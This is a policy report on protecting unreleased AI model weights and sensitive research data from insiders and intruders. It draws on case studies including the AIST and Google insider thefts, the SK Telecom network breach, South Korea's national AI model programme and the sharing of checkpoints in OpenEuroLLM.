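AIST stated in July 2023 that it had learned of the leak about a year earlier, which was roughly four years after the email. It had taken 102 days to notice the outside intruders, whom it discovered two months before Quan sent the file. An insider is harder to spot because there is no strange login, but in this case there were other signs. AIST found that Quan had held several undeclared outside jobs. DW's *Japan: Data leak case sparks concern over foreign scientists* (2023) cites a newspaper's finding that he had been a professor in Beijing since 2006, and Chemistry World reported that he was suspected of joining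 Thousand Talents, a Chinese state recruitment programme. A professorship is hard to hide, so a periodic search of public sources might have raised questions years before the leak.

### What AIST changed

Before the leak became public, AIST already screened job candidates for suitability, trained staff in information security and applied export controls to technology sharing. After discovering the leak, it set up an economic security office, banned external storage media and added monitoring. After the arrest, AIST announced stricter vetting of new staff and visitors, tighter limits on access to technical information, special training, and a review by outside experts.

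The most detailed change is a regulation, in force since October 2023, that requires each research group leader at AIST to interview staff and designate "important technologies", meaning advanced technologies whose misuse abroad could endanger national security. Staff must keep digital files about these technologies in a cloud service approved by the institute and lock away paper records. For the most sensitive of these technologies, the head of the research unit also sets access rules, which senior managers check.

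This would protect an AI model that everyone knows about. It would be less effective in a case like Quan's, because a group leader learns about research by asking the people who do it, and Quan kept his project from the institute. The ban on storage media would not have stopped an email, though monitoring might have caught one sent to a company abroad with a confidential attachment.

AIST counts 12,322 people involved in its research and development. Nearly half are visitors and others outside its regular workforce. Only 2,287 are permanent research staff, so a vetting system designed around them would cover fewer than one in five of the people involved.

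### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal account on Google's cloud service between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training large models. In June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He moved the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

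A limit on outgoing traffic is one of the best defences against the theft of weights, but it would not have stopped these uploads, because two thousand pages is a tiny amount of data and the files went to a service that Google itself runs. A rival with these documents would still have to buy chips and train a model, so they are worth less than weights to a rival that wants a model quickly, though they may be worth more to one that wants to go on building models for years.

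A jury convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that Ding only intended to "make money off the Chinese government".

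On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding for the thefts to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, but in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five entities, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

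Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped Ding in court, but it should worry employers, because a clumsy thief kept uploading documents for eleven months at Google, which has far more security staff than any university.

Courts also punish such thefts very unevenly, so deterrence is hard to rely on. In April 2026 a court in Taiwan sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison for obtaining chip secrets from the manufacturer TSMC through former colleagues, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Chen passed the secrets to his new employer, a subsidiary of a Japanese supplier.

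### Foreign nationals at the US laboratories

The US Department of Energy's laboratories employ and host many foreign scientists, mostly for unclassified work. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The total combines long-term staff with short visits and remote access, so it does not show how many people could reach anything sensitive.

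Under the department's Order 142.3B, a foreign national needs approval for unclassified access that is not open to the public. Each visitor has a host at the laboratory who is responsible for them. Specialists consider counterintelligence and export control, and people from countries on the department's sensitive list face further checks against government records. The list includes more than the usual rivals. In 2025 the department added South Korea, a US ally with a large national AI programme.

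Congress went further for the three nuclear weapons laboratories. A law passed in December 2024 and effective from April 2025 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from these laboratories' non-public areas unless the department grants a waiver. At all the laboratories, a separate departmental order forbids staff and contractors, including Americans, to join talent recruitment programmes run by those governments.

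These rules control who gets in, while the department's insider threat programme, set up in 2014, is supposed to notice when someone already inside becomes a danger. In *Nuclear Security* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had still not carried out seven required measures, even though independent reviewers had given it nearly 50 findings and recommendations. Responsibility was split between its security and counterintelligence offices. As with the department's network security, the split is a weakness, because warning signs in two offices may look harmless until someone puts them together.

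### Scientists recruited from Los Alamos

The best-known evidence for stricter rules is *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), by Strider Technologies, a US company that sells intelligence on economic espionage. The report used public sources to identify 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and then moved to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research. Some later worked on hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep underground, drones and quieter submarines. Fifteen had been permanent staff at Los Alamos, and 13 of them joined Chinese state talent programmes. At least one had held a Q clearance, which gives access to top-secret nuclear information.

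The research shows that China's government deliberately recruited from Los Alamos, with some success, but it is much weaker evidence of theft. Taking a job in China was legal, and most of the 162 had been visitors or postdoctoral researchers, for whom going home is a normal next step. The total is about five people a year over 34 years. Judging whether that is high requires knowing how many Chinese scientists worked at Los Alamos over those years, and how many stayed in the United States and contributed to American research. Strider sells services to organisations worried about this problem, which is a reason to check its interpretation but not to dismiss its count.

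In AI, a researcher's skills may matter more than any file. Someone who has trained several large models remembers which approaches failed, and vetting cannot remove that knowledge when they leave.

### What each kind of vetting can catch

Vetting covers several different checks, some of which take place once and some of which continue throughout a person's employment.

| Method | What it involves | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
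|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | Identity, qualifications, references and criminal record, before hiring | False CVs, past offences, existing ties to a rival | Anything that changes later |
| Security clearance | A government inquiry into finances, foreign contacts and conduct, often with interviews | Debts, hidden relationships, openings for blackmail | People with clean records; staff whose work is unclassified |
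| Review of access and outside interests | Regular checks of who can open which files, and declarations of other jobs and shareholdings | Leftover permissions, conflicts of interest | Interests that nobody declares |
| Monitoring | Logs of copying, email and logins, with alerts | Unusually large or odd transfers | Small transfers; administrators who can change the logs |
| Two-person rule | A second authorised person must approve an action | One person copying weights alone | Two people working together; memorised knowledge |

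A check at hiring would not have caught Quan or Ding, because AIST hired Quan four years before his reported professorship began and Ding worked at Google for three years before his first theft. A clearance might have helped, because investigators would have periodically asked both men about foreign business interests. But governments generally reserve clearances for people who handle classified information, so most national developers cannot offer them to their staff.

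A regular search for outside business interests looks the most useful measure in both cases, since each man was helping to run a company in the same field as his job. Such searches are cheap, but they must cover foreign company registers and foreign university websites, because someone planning a theft will not disclose those interests honestly.

The two-person rule works better for model weights than for research notes. Few people ever have a good reason to copy a complete set of weights, so requiring a second approval takes little time, whereas a laboratory could not function if every email needed one. But the second person has to be independent. At AIST, the natural choice to approve Quan's actions would have been the assistant who also worked for his company.

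### Rules in four countries

Governments differ on whether to vet people because of their nationality or because of what they will have access to.

| Country | Main rules for researchers | Role of nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | A clearance system, in force since May 2025, for people who handle protected economic security information held by the government; export controls on sharing technology with residents under strong foreign influence | Investigators ask about it, but it does not decide the result |
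| Netherlands | A bill published in 2025 would screen researchers and master's students who want access to sensitive technology | None in principle: the bill covers Dutch and other EU citizens too |
| United Kingdom | Foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects, including AI, need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme | Decisive: citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt |
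| United States | Access reviews at the national laboratories; bans on certain foreign talent programmes for federally funded researchers | Decisive at the weapons laboratories, one factor elsewhere |

Japan's clearance law would not have covered Quan's chemistry research because it was AIST's own work, not protected government information. Japan relies on softer measures for most of its public research. The council of Japan's national research institutes (2025) reports that its 26 members, including AIST and RIKEN, manage risks with a checklist from the Cabinet Office. A government expert panel added a manual of research security procedures in December 2025. The National Institute of Informatics, which leads the LLM-jp language models, does not belong to the council, the group that has worked on research security longest.

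Criminal law offers weaker protection than the maximum sentences suggest. Britain's National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years in prison for obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power. But prosecutors have to prove the link to that power, and the espionage charges against Ding failed for lack of such a link.

### The case against screening by nationality

Closer screening of citizens from the few countries known to recruit scientists most aggressively has some logic, since Quan and Ding are both Chinese nationals who took secrets for companies in China, but it would have missed several other known insiders. Takashi Kubota, a former employee of Japan's Sekisui Chemical, was convicted of leaking smartphone technology to a Chinese firm, Jiji Press reported in 2021. In 2020 Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos physicist and US citizen, admitted lying about his involvement with Thousand Talents.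 Chen's theft in Taiwan benefited a company from a friendly country.

The larger objection comes from the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and related offences. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs rather than with theft. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a first jury failed to reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a year after his arrest. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate somewhat understates the programme's success, because many of the defendants who had not been convicted were abroad or awaiting trial.

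Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, said he had found no sign that prejudice drove the prosecutions, but accepted that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful impression. Some cases from the same years were strong, such as that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years in prison for trying to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation. Suspicion of the prosecutors continued after the initiative ended. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

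There is good evidence of the risk of losing talent. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. Forty-two percent were afraid to conduct research in the United States, and 61 percent had thought about leaving. Many of those may never leave, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Still, a policy that pushes experienced researchers towards China gives China the knowledge the policy is meant to protect.

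Overzealous enforcement can also hurt a country's own citizens. In 2020 Japanese police arrested three people from Ohkawara Kakohki, a machinery maker, for exporting spray dryers without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the charges just before the trial because they doubted the rules covered the machines. According to CISTEC (2025), a Japanese trade-control association, two of the three spent nearly a year in detention, and the third fell ill in custody and died before the case ended.

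Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid when nearly everyone being screened is innocent. Suppose that eight of the 8,000 Chinese and Russian citizens with access to the US laboratories intended to steal something, and that screening caught 80 percent of thieves but wrongly flagged 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about six of the eight thieves and about 400 innocent people. Real error rates are unknown, but any plausible figures give a similar imbalance. A flag therefore justifies looking more closely at someone's access and outside interests, but it is a poor reason to refuse or prosecute them.

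A national developer can avoid much of this by vetting only the people who can access the weights. If only 20 people can copy an unreleased model, the developer can examine all 20 thoroughly, regardless of nationality, without vetting the other researchers.

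## South Korea's state-funded models and the SK Telecom break-in

South Korea pays companies to build its national AI models, so the security of an unreleased model depends on how well its developer protects its network. Intruders had access to the systems of one of these companies, the mobile operator SK Telecom, for more than three and a half years. The government published its findings on the breach in July 2025 and chose SK Telecom for the AI model programme a month later.

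### A competition between companies

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the programme in June 2025. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry originally wanted a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Fifteen consortia applied, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research.

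The five consortia were to share 200 billion won (about $145 million) in support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. This included 10 billion won for shared datasets, some from the National Archives and the statistics office, and 20 billion won for broadcast video. Kan and colleagues put the whole programme's budget at about $350 million.

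The ministry also rented chips equivalent to about 3,000 Nvidia H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. Rented chips normally stay in their owner's data centre, so some teams probably trained unreleased models on a rival's machines. A break-in at SK Telecom or Naver could have exposed other companies' weights as well as its own.

About every six months, the ministry reviews the teams and drops at least one. In the first review, in January 2026, NC AI came last. The ministry also disqualified Naver for using parts of Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound. It later admitted a startup, Motif Technologies, to fill the vacancy. In the August review, Motif had the best benchmark results but the lowest marks from experts and users. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the full scores.

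| Team leader | Position in late 2026 | Score in August 2026, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Still competing | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Still competing | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | Still competing | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | Dropped in August 2026 | 65.8 |
| Naver Cloud | Disqualified in January 2026 | None |
| NC AI | Dropped in January 2026 | None |

The three remaining teams each receive about 1,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The ministry plans to choose two winners in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

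### When the weights become public

Kan and colleagues write that the rules require teams to make all technical components of their models open source. When the ministry announced the five teams, it said only that they had proposed open-source policies that would let other companies use the models commercially. Neither account gives a release deadline or says whether teams must publish checkpoints from earlier in training.

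All four teams then competing released their newest models in July 2026, a few weeks before the August results. If they keep to that pattern, a thief would get a model at most a few months before its release. SK Telecom's entry, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*) and would fill about 1.4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Some of the expert reviewers reportedly worried that Motif's technology could go abroad through its foreign investors. Kan and colleagues find this puzzling, since the teams have to publish their technology anyway. The worry makes more sense if the reviewers were thinking of the staff's experience, which the teams can't publish.

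### How the intruders got into SK Telecom

In April 2025, SK Telecom reported a theft of data from its phone network. The ministry investigated with private experts and published its final findings on July 4. The investigators inspected all 42,605 SK Telecom servers and found 33 kinds of malware on 28 of them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025). Twenty-seven of the 33 were versions of BPFDoor, a program that lets an outsider return to a server without passing the normal login checks.

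According to Asia Business Daily's *Government: "SKT Negligent in USIM Leak Incident"*, the intruders installed malware on August 6, 2021, on a server in a management network that was connected to the internet. That server stored unencrypted usernames and passwords for other servers. By December the intruders had reached the home subscriber servers, which a mobile network uses to check which phones may connect. On April 18, 2025, they copied 9.82 gigabytes of data from three of these servers.

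The stolen data covered effectively every customer and included about 26.96 million subscriber numbers, the codes that identify SIM cards to the network. South Korea's privacy regulator puts the number of people affected at about 23 million.

SK Telecom had missed a warning in February 2022, when one of its servers restarted abnormally. Staff handled the problem without telling the authorities, although the law required companies to report security incidents immediately. They also read only one of six logs from the infected server. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, said the other five could have led them to the malware on a home subscriber server.

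Officials disagree about how much SK Telecom knew in 2022. The ministry's findings treat the episode as a breach that the company should have reported. But *'개인정보 유출' SKT 1348억, KT 540억* (안, 2026) quotes an official at the privacy regulator who said that SK Telecom had not knowingly failed to report a malware infection in 2022. The official said the earlier intrusion was discovered only during the investigation of the 2025 theft. Both accounts could be partly right if staff dealt with one faulty server and did not understand what had happened to it.

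### Causes, remedies and suspects

The ministry named three causes: poor management of account credentials, an inadequate response to the earlier incident, and too little encryption of important data. For example, SK Telecom had not encrypted its customers' SIM authentication keys, which could help a thief clone a SIM card. The industry's international association recommends encrypting these keys, and both of SK Telecom's main domestic rivals did.

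The investigators recommended antivirus software and tools that record and analyse activity on every server. They also wanted SK Telecom to check all its equipment for flaws at least once a quarter and have its chief information security officer report directly to the chief executive. The ministry required a plan by the end of July 2025 and said it would check the company's progress in November or December. It also ruled that customers could cancel their contracts without a penalty.

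The company also broke reporting rules in 2025. It missed the 24-hour deadline for reporting the theft, and it gave investigators two servers in a condition that made forensic examination impossible, according to the Chosun Ilbo's *SK Telecom ordered to waive cancellation fees after data breach*. The ministry said it would ask for a criminal investigation into the servers. In August 2025 the privacy regulator imposed a record fine of 134.8 billion won, more than $90 million, which SK Telecom challenged in court.

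Nobody has publicly established who the intruders were. The Korea Times' *27 mil. user records leaked in SK Telecom data breach* (2025) reports that security companies link BPFDoor mainly to Red Menshen, a hacking group based in China. BPFDoor's source code leaked in 2022, after which anyone could have adapted it. But the intruders had entered SK Telecom's core network by December 2021, before the leak, which makes the link to Red Menshen somewhat stronger. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity adviser to South Korea's president, suspected espionage because the stolen data had not appeared for sale.

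### What the break-in shows about model security

The intruders broke into a telephone network, and nothing published suggests that they accessed SK Telecom's AI systems or copied any model weights. The company was already training language models during those years, but it discovered the break-in before the national programme began. The break-in is therefore evidence of how well the company detected and reported intruders, but only indirect evidence of how well it protects models.

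SK Telecom's record on detection was very poor. The intruders had been inside for 1,351 days when they copied the subscriber data, about seven times as long as the Australian National University took to discover the breach of its records. For about two and a half years of that period, investigators had no logs that could show whether data had left, so they could not rule out earlier thefts. Even with outgoing traffic capped at 1 megabit per second, intruders with access to the weights could copy a model the size of A.X K2 in about 127 days, or ten times in 1,351 days.

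SK Telecom may protect its AI computers better than it protected its phone network. But large companies often use the same administrators, login systems and management tools in several departments, and an intruder who finds passwords stored in plain text can use them on any system that accepts them. After such a break-in, a developer would need to check whether any of the exposed accounts also gave access to its model weights.

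South Korean law also gave companies little financial reason to report a break-in promptly. SK Telecom faced a fine of at most 30 million won (about $22,000) for reporting late. The privacy fine was about 4,500 times as large, and the chief executive had estimated that letting customers leave without penalty could cost the company more than 7 trillion won over three years. A company that lost unreleased weights might be even more tempted to stay silent, because its customers wouldn't notice the loss.

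Two other Korean mobile operators made investigations harder. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the privacy regulator, found that KT learned of infected servers in March 2024 but did not report them, and that it deleted logs from ten servers in April 2025 while the government was checking whether KT had also been infected (PIPC, 2026). LG Uplus, a member of LG AI Research's team in the national programme, reinstalled or decommissioned affected servers before the regulator could examine them. The regulator referred LG Uplus to criminal investigators, who have not yet established whether it meant to destroy evidence.

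PIPC found that existing penalties for tampering with evidence applied only once an investigation had begun. The regulator wants to punish earlier tampering too, reward whistleblowers and gain the power to order companies to preserve evidence after an incident. These changes would mainly protect personal data, so they would help in a theft of model weights only if the intruders had also reached personal data or the government extended the rules.

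### Changes at SK Telecom since 2025

In July 2025 SK Telecom promised to spend 700 billion won on security over five years and double its security team. It also said it would set up a red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

SK Telecom's security white paper, *SKT 정보보호백서 2025*, reports that the company had finished 171 of 257 planned improvements by June 2026 and would complete the last in 2027. The company had encrypted the SIM authentication keys and completed 14 of 16 tasks on accounts and permissions. It had also completed 15 of 18 tasks on dividing its network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another. These tasks deal directly with the weaknesses the intruders exploited.

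The company reported these figures itself, and the number of finished tasks does not show that the defences would stop a similar intruder. The white paper's chapter on technical defences covers customer data, servers, accounts and suppliers, but includes no measures specific to model weights. Some of the general measures would also protect weights if the company applies them to its training machines.

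### The Naver-led cybersecurity model

Naver lost its place in the main competition, but in September 2026 a consortium it leads won a separate state project to build AI for cybersecurity, beating a bid led by SK Telecom. The consortium has 32 members, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). The government is lending it up to 256 B200 chips for ten months, and Naver is adding 4,000 of its own.

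The consortium plans two models of about 700 billion parameters each, one specialising in defence and the other in attack. It intends to release them as open source for commercial use, according to Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026). Criminals could then download the attack model as easily as Korean security companies could. Until the release, each member that receives a copy of the weights gives thieves another target.

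The training data may need more protection than the weights, and for much longer. It totals about 830 terabytes, some of it from Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs nuclear plants, and KEPCO KDN, an IT company that serves the electricity grid. Other suppliers include the Financial Security Institute and LG Uplus, the telecom operator accused of disposing of affected servers.

The consortium has not published a detailed list of the data, but Financial News describes it as real operational data for training models on actual threats. It probably includes records of attacks and network activity. Such records could reveal what equipment a power company uses and which kinds of attack its staff fail to notice. Details of the equipment could stay useful to an attacker far longer than stolen passwords, which can be changed within a day, because a power station may keep the same control equipment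 for decades.

Pooling the data makes it a more attractive target. A spy interested in South Korea's power stations, banks and phone networks would normally have to break into each of them. If the consortium stores the data together, one break-in might be enough.

A limit on outgoing traffic also protects the data less well than the weights. A thief needs all or nearly all of the weight file to run a model, but a few well-chosen gigabytes of security records could be valuable by themselves. The table compares transfer times under a cap of 1 megabit per second.

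| Material | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data taken from SK Telecom | 9.82 gigabytes | 22 hours |
| One of the planned cybersecurity models, at two bytes per parameter | 1.4 terabytes | 130 days |
| All the cybersecurity training data | 830 terabytes | 210 years |

Under a cap that would delay the theft of a model for months, a thief would therefore need less than a day to take as much data as SK Telecom lost. To protect the records, the consortium would have to encrypt them, restrict who can open them, and remove names, addresses and network details that the models do not need.

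Removing such details before training also matters because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Anyone who downloaded the finished models might be able to extract some of the secrets left in the data.

### National security and the teams' contracts

South Korean officials increasingly describe the national models as a matter of national security, but they usually mean using the models to defend the country, seldom protecting them from theft. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself. The security committee of South Korea's presidential AI council then agreed that the government should turn the programme into an "enhancing security capabilities project", according to Digital Today. A council official said changes to the programme's budget or structure were not yet under discussion.

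In CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim point out that the country's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, excludes national defence and security uses and contains no specific measures against hacking. They want the government to treat AI, including its data and chips, as a strategic asset.

No security terms from the teams' contracts appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a team must keep its weights separate from its other systems or tell the ministry if someone steals them. The ministry could easily require both, because the teams depend on it for chips and it reviews them about every six months. In the August review, it gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user ratings, with no separate score for the security of a developer's network. In November, while the ministry and the teams were still discussing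 the next review, 김 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, reported a proposal to hide the developers' names from the people testing the models.

Security terms will matter more for the next programme, a separate effort to build a frontier model. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in it from March 2027. Ryu called the model a national security and strategic asset that should come close to China's best open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). In October the ministry had not decided who could take part or whether to allow foreign investment.

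Security requirements would be especially important if the government keeps the frontier model closed. The ministry plans to invite bids as soon as the National Assembly passes the 2027 budget (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). Including these requirements in that invitation would be easier than imposing them on a company that has already received the money.

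## OpenEuroLLM and the sharing of unreleased weights among partners

When several organisations build a model together, they have to decide which of them may hold its weights before release. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project to build open language models for Europe, has 20 members, and the Naver-led consortium in South Korea has 32.

Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM and the company AMD Silo AI co-leads it, according to the project's *First year progress and next steps* (2026). The project's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists the partners, which include the universities of Oslo and Helsinki, Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS institute, the companies Aleph Alpha and LightOn, and public computing centres. They come from at least nine countries: Czechia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. ELLIS's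 *OpenEuroLLM*, a page from one of the partner institutes, puts the budget at €37.4 million.

The partners work on shared public supercomputers. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM announced that it had received more than 10 million GPU hours on LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). Jupiter is at Jülich, one of the centres that intruders disrupted in 2020 using stolen login keys.

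The project's first official model, Prelude 9B, has about 9 billion parameters and came out in early December 2026. The first models had been due on July 31, according to OpenEuroLLM in *OELLM's Deliverables*, and the final ones are due in January 2028. OpenEuroLLM has begun work on a model with 32 billion parameters.

### What the project has published about access

OpenEuroLLM does not appear to have published any rule on who may hold unreleased weights. Its schedule of formal outputs includes no data management plan, the document in which research projects usually set out how they store and share data. *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025) requires partners to give each other 30 days' notice before publishing, to avoid conflicts over confidentiality or intellectual property. This rule covers papers and does not restrict who copies files within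 the consortium. The strategy is labelled "Sensitive" on its cover, but anyone can download it from the project's website.

OpenEuroLLM's software for setting up researchers' accounts creates the same folders on LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and JUWELS, an older machine at Jülich. Each researcher gets their own folders for evaluation results and downloads, but the checkpoint folders are labelled "Shared across users", both for the main training run and for the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

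"Users" here probably means members of the project, not everyone with an account on the machine. On LUMI, each project has a user group that controls access to its files, according to the March 2026 course notes *Getting Access to LUMI*. *File Systems and Data Management*, from Cineca, the centre that runs Leonardo, describes storage areas that all collaborators on a project can open. Someone who joined OpenEuroLLM to clean data or test translations could therefore read the checkpoints too, unless the project has set narrower permissions, which we can't tell from a folder's label.

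The project is more open with its training data. In *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets*, Oepen, Bañón and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of about 110 terabytes that every user of the host machine may read, including those outside the project. They say the European centres could add project-specific access controls but do not expect the collection to need them. Such broad read access is reasonable for datasets that anyone can already download, but it would be a poor default for unreleased weights.

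### Where the copies arise

Training produces the first copies. OpenEuroLLM saved a checkpoint of Prelude every 2,400 steps, or nearly 500 over the planned 1,192,093 steps. Each is 18.19 gigabytes in the format the project publishes, so the full set would take up about 9 terabytes. Developers often delete most of their early checkpoints but keep the late ones in case a later change makes the model worse.

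LUMI's *Overview* warns that none of the machine's storage is backed up and advises users to keep secure copies of important data elsewhere. Cineca does not back up the project work area on Leonardo either. A careful team will therefore keep a second copy of a late checkpoint, perhaps at another centre or on a university server. LUMI also deletes a project's data 90 days after the project ends, so anyone who wants to keep a checkpoint has to move it by then, possibly to whatever storage is available.

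Transfers between centres create more copies of the weights. OpenEuroLLM has built its software to run on several machines so that it does not depend on any one of them, and a team that moves to another machine must transfer the weights too. For the training data, Oepen and colleagues planned to use scheduled programs that automatically copy new files from LUMI to the other centres. If the project used the same method for checkpoints, it would copy each new one to several centres without anyone deciding that it was needed there.

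The partners who evaluate the model also need access. OpenEuroLLM has an evaluation tool for five machines, including Snellius in the Netherlands. The compute nodes usually have no internet connection, so the tool first downloads the model to storage on the machine. The project's account software gives each person their own download folder, so ten people testing the same model on one machine could create ten copies. They can avoid this by loading the model from a common folder. *1M*, ENCCS's notes for a course on Leonardo, recommends storing models in a shared area so that students can open them directly.

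Fine-tuning teams, who train the model further for particular tasks, start with the full weights and save new versions as they go. Most of these versions would be about as useful to a thief as the original. A company in the consortium might also fine-tune the model on its own machines for a customer, using data the customer considers confidential.

Finally, some copies may reach laptops. Prelude fits on an ordinary USB stick, and the 32-billion-parameter model would take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Researchers can run the evaluation tool on their own computers for small tests, and the account software creates its folders in the user's home directory if it does not recognise the machine. Neither feature proves that anyone has put unreleased weights on a laptop. But RAND's rules forbid such copies from SL2 upwards, and a consortium that wants to follow those rules has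 to tell its researchers not to make them.

### An illustrative count

Suppose each of 20 partners lets 10 people read the weights of one model and stores three copies, one each for work, evaluation and backup. Then 200 people could leak the model, and an intruder could target any of 60 copies. The table compares this with two more restrictive arrangements. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

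| Arrangement | People who can copy the weights | Stored copies |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 partners hold the weights | 200 | 60 |
| Only 5 partners hold them, with the same habits | 50 | 15 |
| One partner hosts the model and keeps one backup | 10 | 2 |

The figure in the first row is far above the few dozen people that some of RAND's experts would allow. It also leaves out the computing centres' administrators and counts only one version of the model. If every stored copy included the last ten checkpoints, there would be 600 sets of weights to protect.

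The actual numbers of copies and people with access at OpenEuroLLM are not public. Its shared folders probably keep the number of copies well below 60, because many people can use the same files, but they do not reduce the number of people with access. Removing spare copies mainly helps against outside intruders, who would otherwise choose the copy with the weakest protection. It does little to prevent a leak if the same 200 people can still read the remaining copy.

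### Two leaks through trusted recipients

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process. It asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the files that people had already downloaded.

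Meta's network security could not protect the weights once Meta had sent them to computers it did not control. Meta had approved people based on their research, which is a poor guide to how carefully they or their colleagues would guard a file. With so many recipients, one careless or disloyal person was enough to make the weights public.

The second leak involved far fewer recipients. In late January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had made the model by training Meta's Llama 2 further. The leaked version was compressed and contained a watermark, a hidden mark meant to show where a copy came from.

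Mistral had chosen the customer but not the employee. A consortium has the same problem with every partner, since the coordinator rarely knows who works there or how the partner supervises them. Vetting may also miss someone with the employee's apparent motive. It looks for debts, foreign ties and second jobs, and an enthusiast who wants to share an interesting model may have none of these.

An outside hacker has to find the weights, gain access and get the files out unnoticed, while a partner's employee may already have the files on their own machine. But leaks of this kind are much easier to discover. Both models appeared on public websites, so their developers knew within days, whereas the Australian National University took 189 days to discover a breach of its records. A spy who obtained weights from a partner would want to keep it secret. The two leaks therefore show that trusted recipients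 are a real risk, but not whether weights leak through recipients more often than hackers steal them.

Publication also spreads the harm more widely. A state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, but any state or criminal can download a model posted on a public forum.

### If the weights will be public anyway

These concerns matter little for Prelude, because OpenEuroLLM intends to publish its models. The project was posting checkpoints by July 2026, while training was still under way. A year earlier, it had released 38 smaller models with their intermediate checkpoints, as OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) describes.

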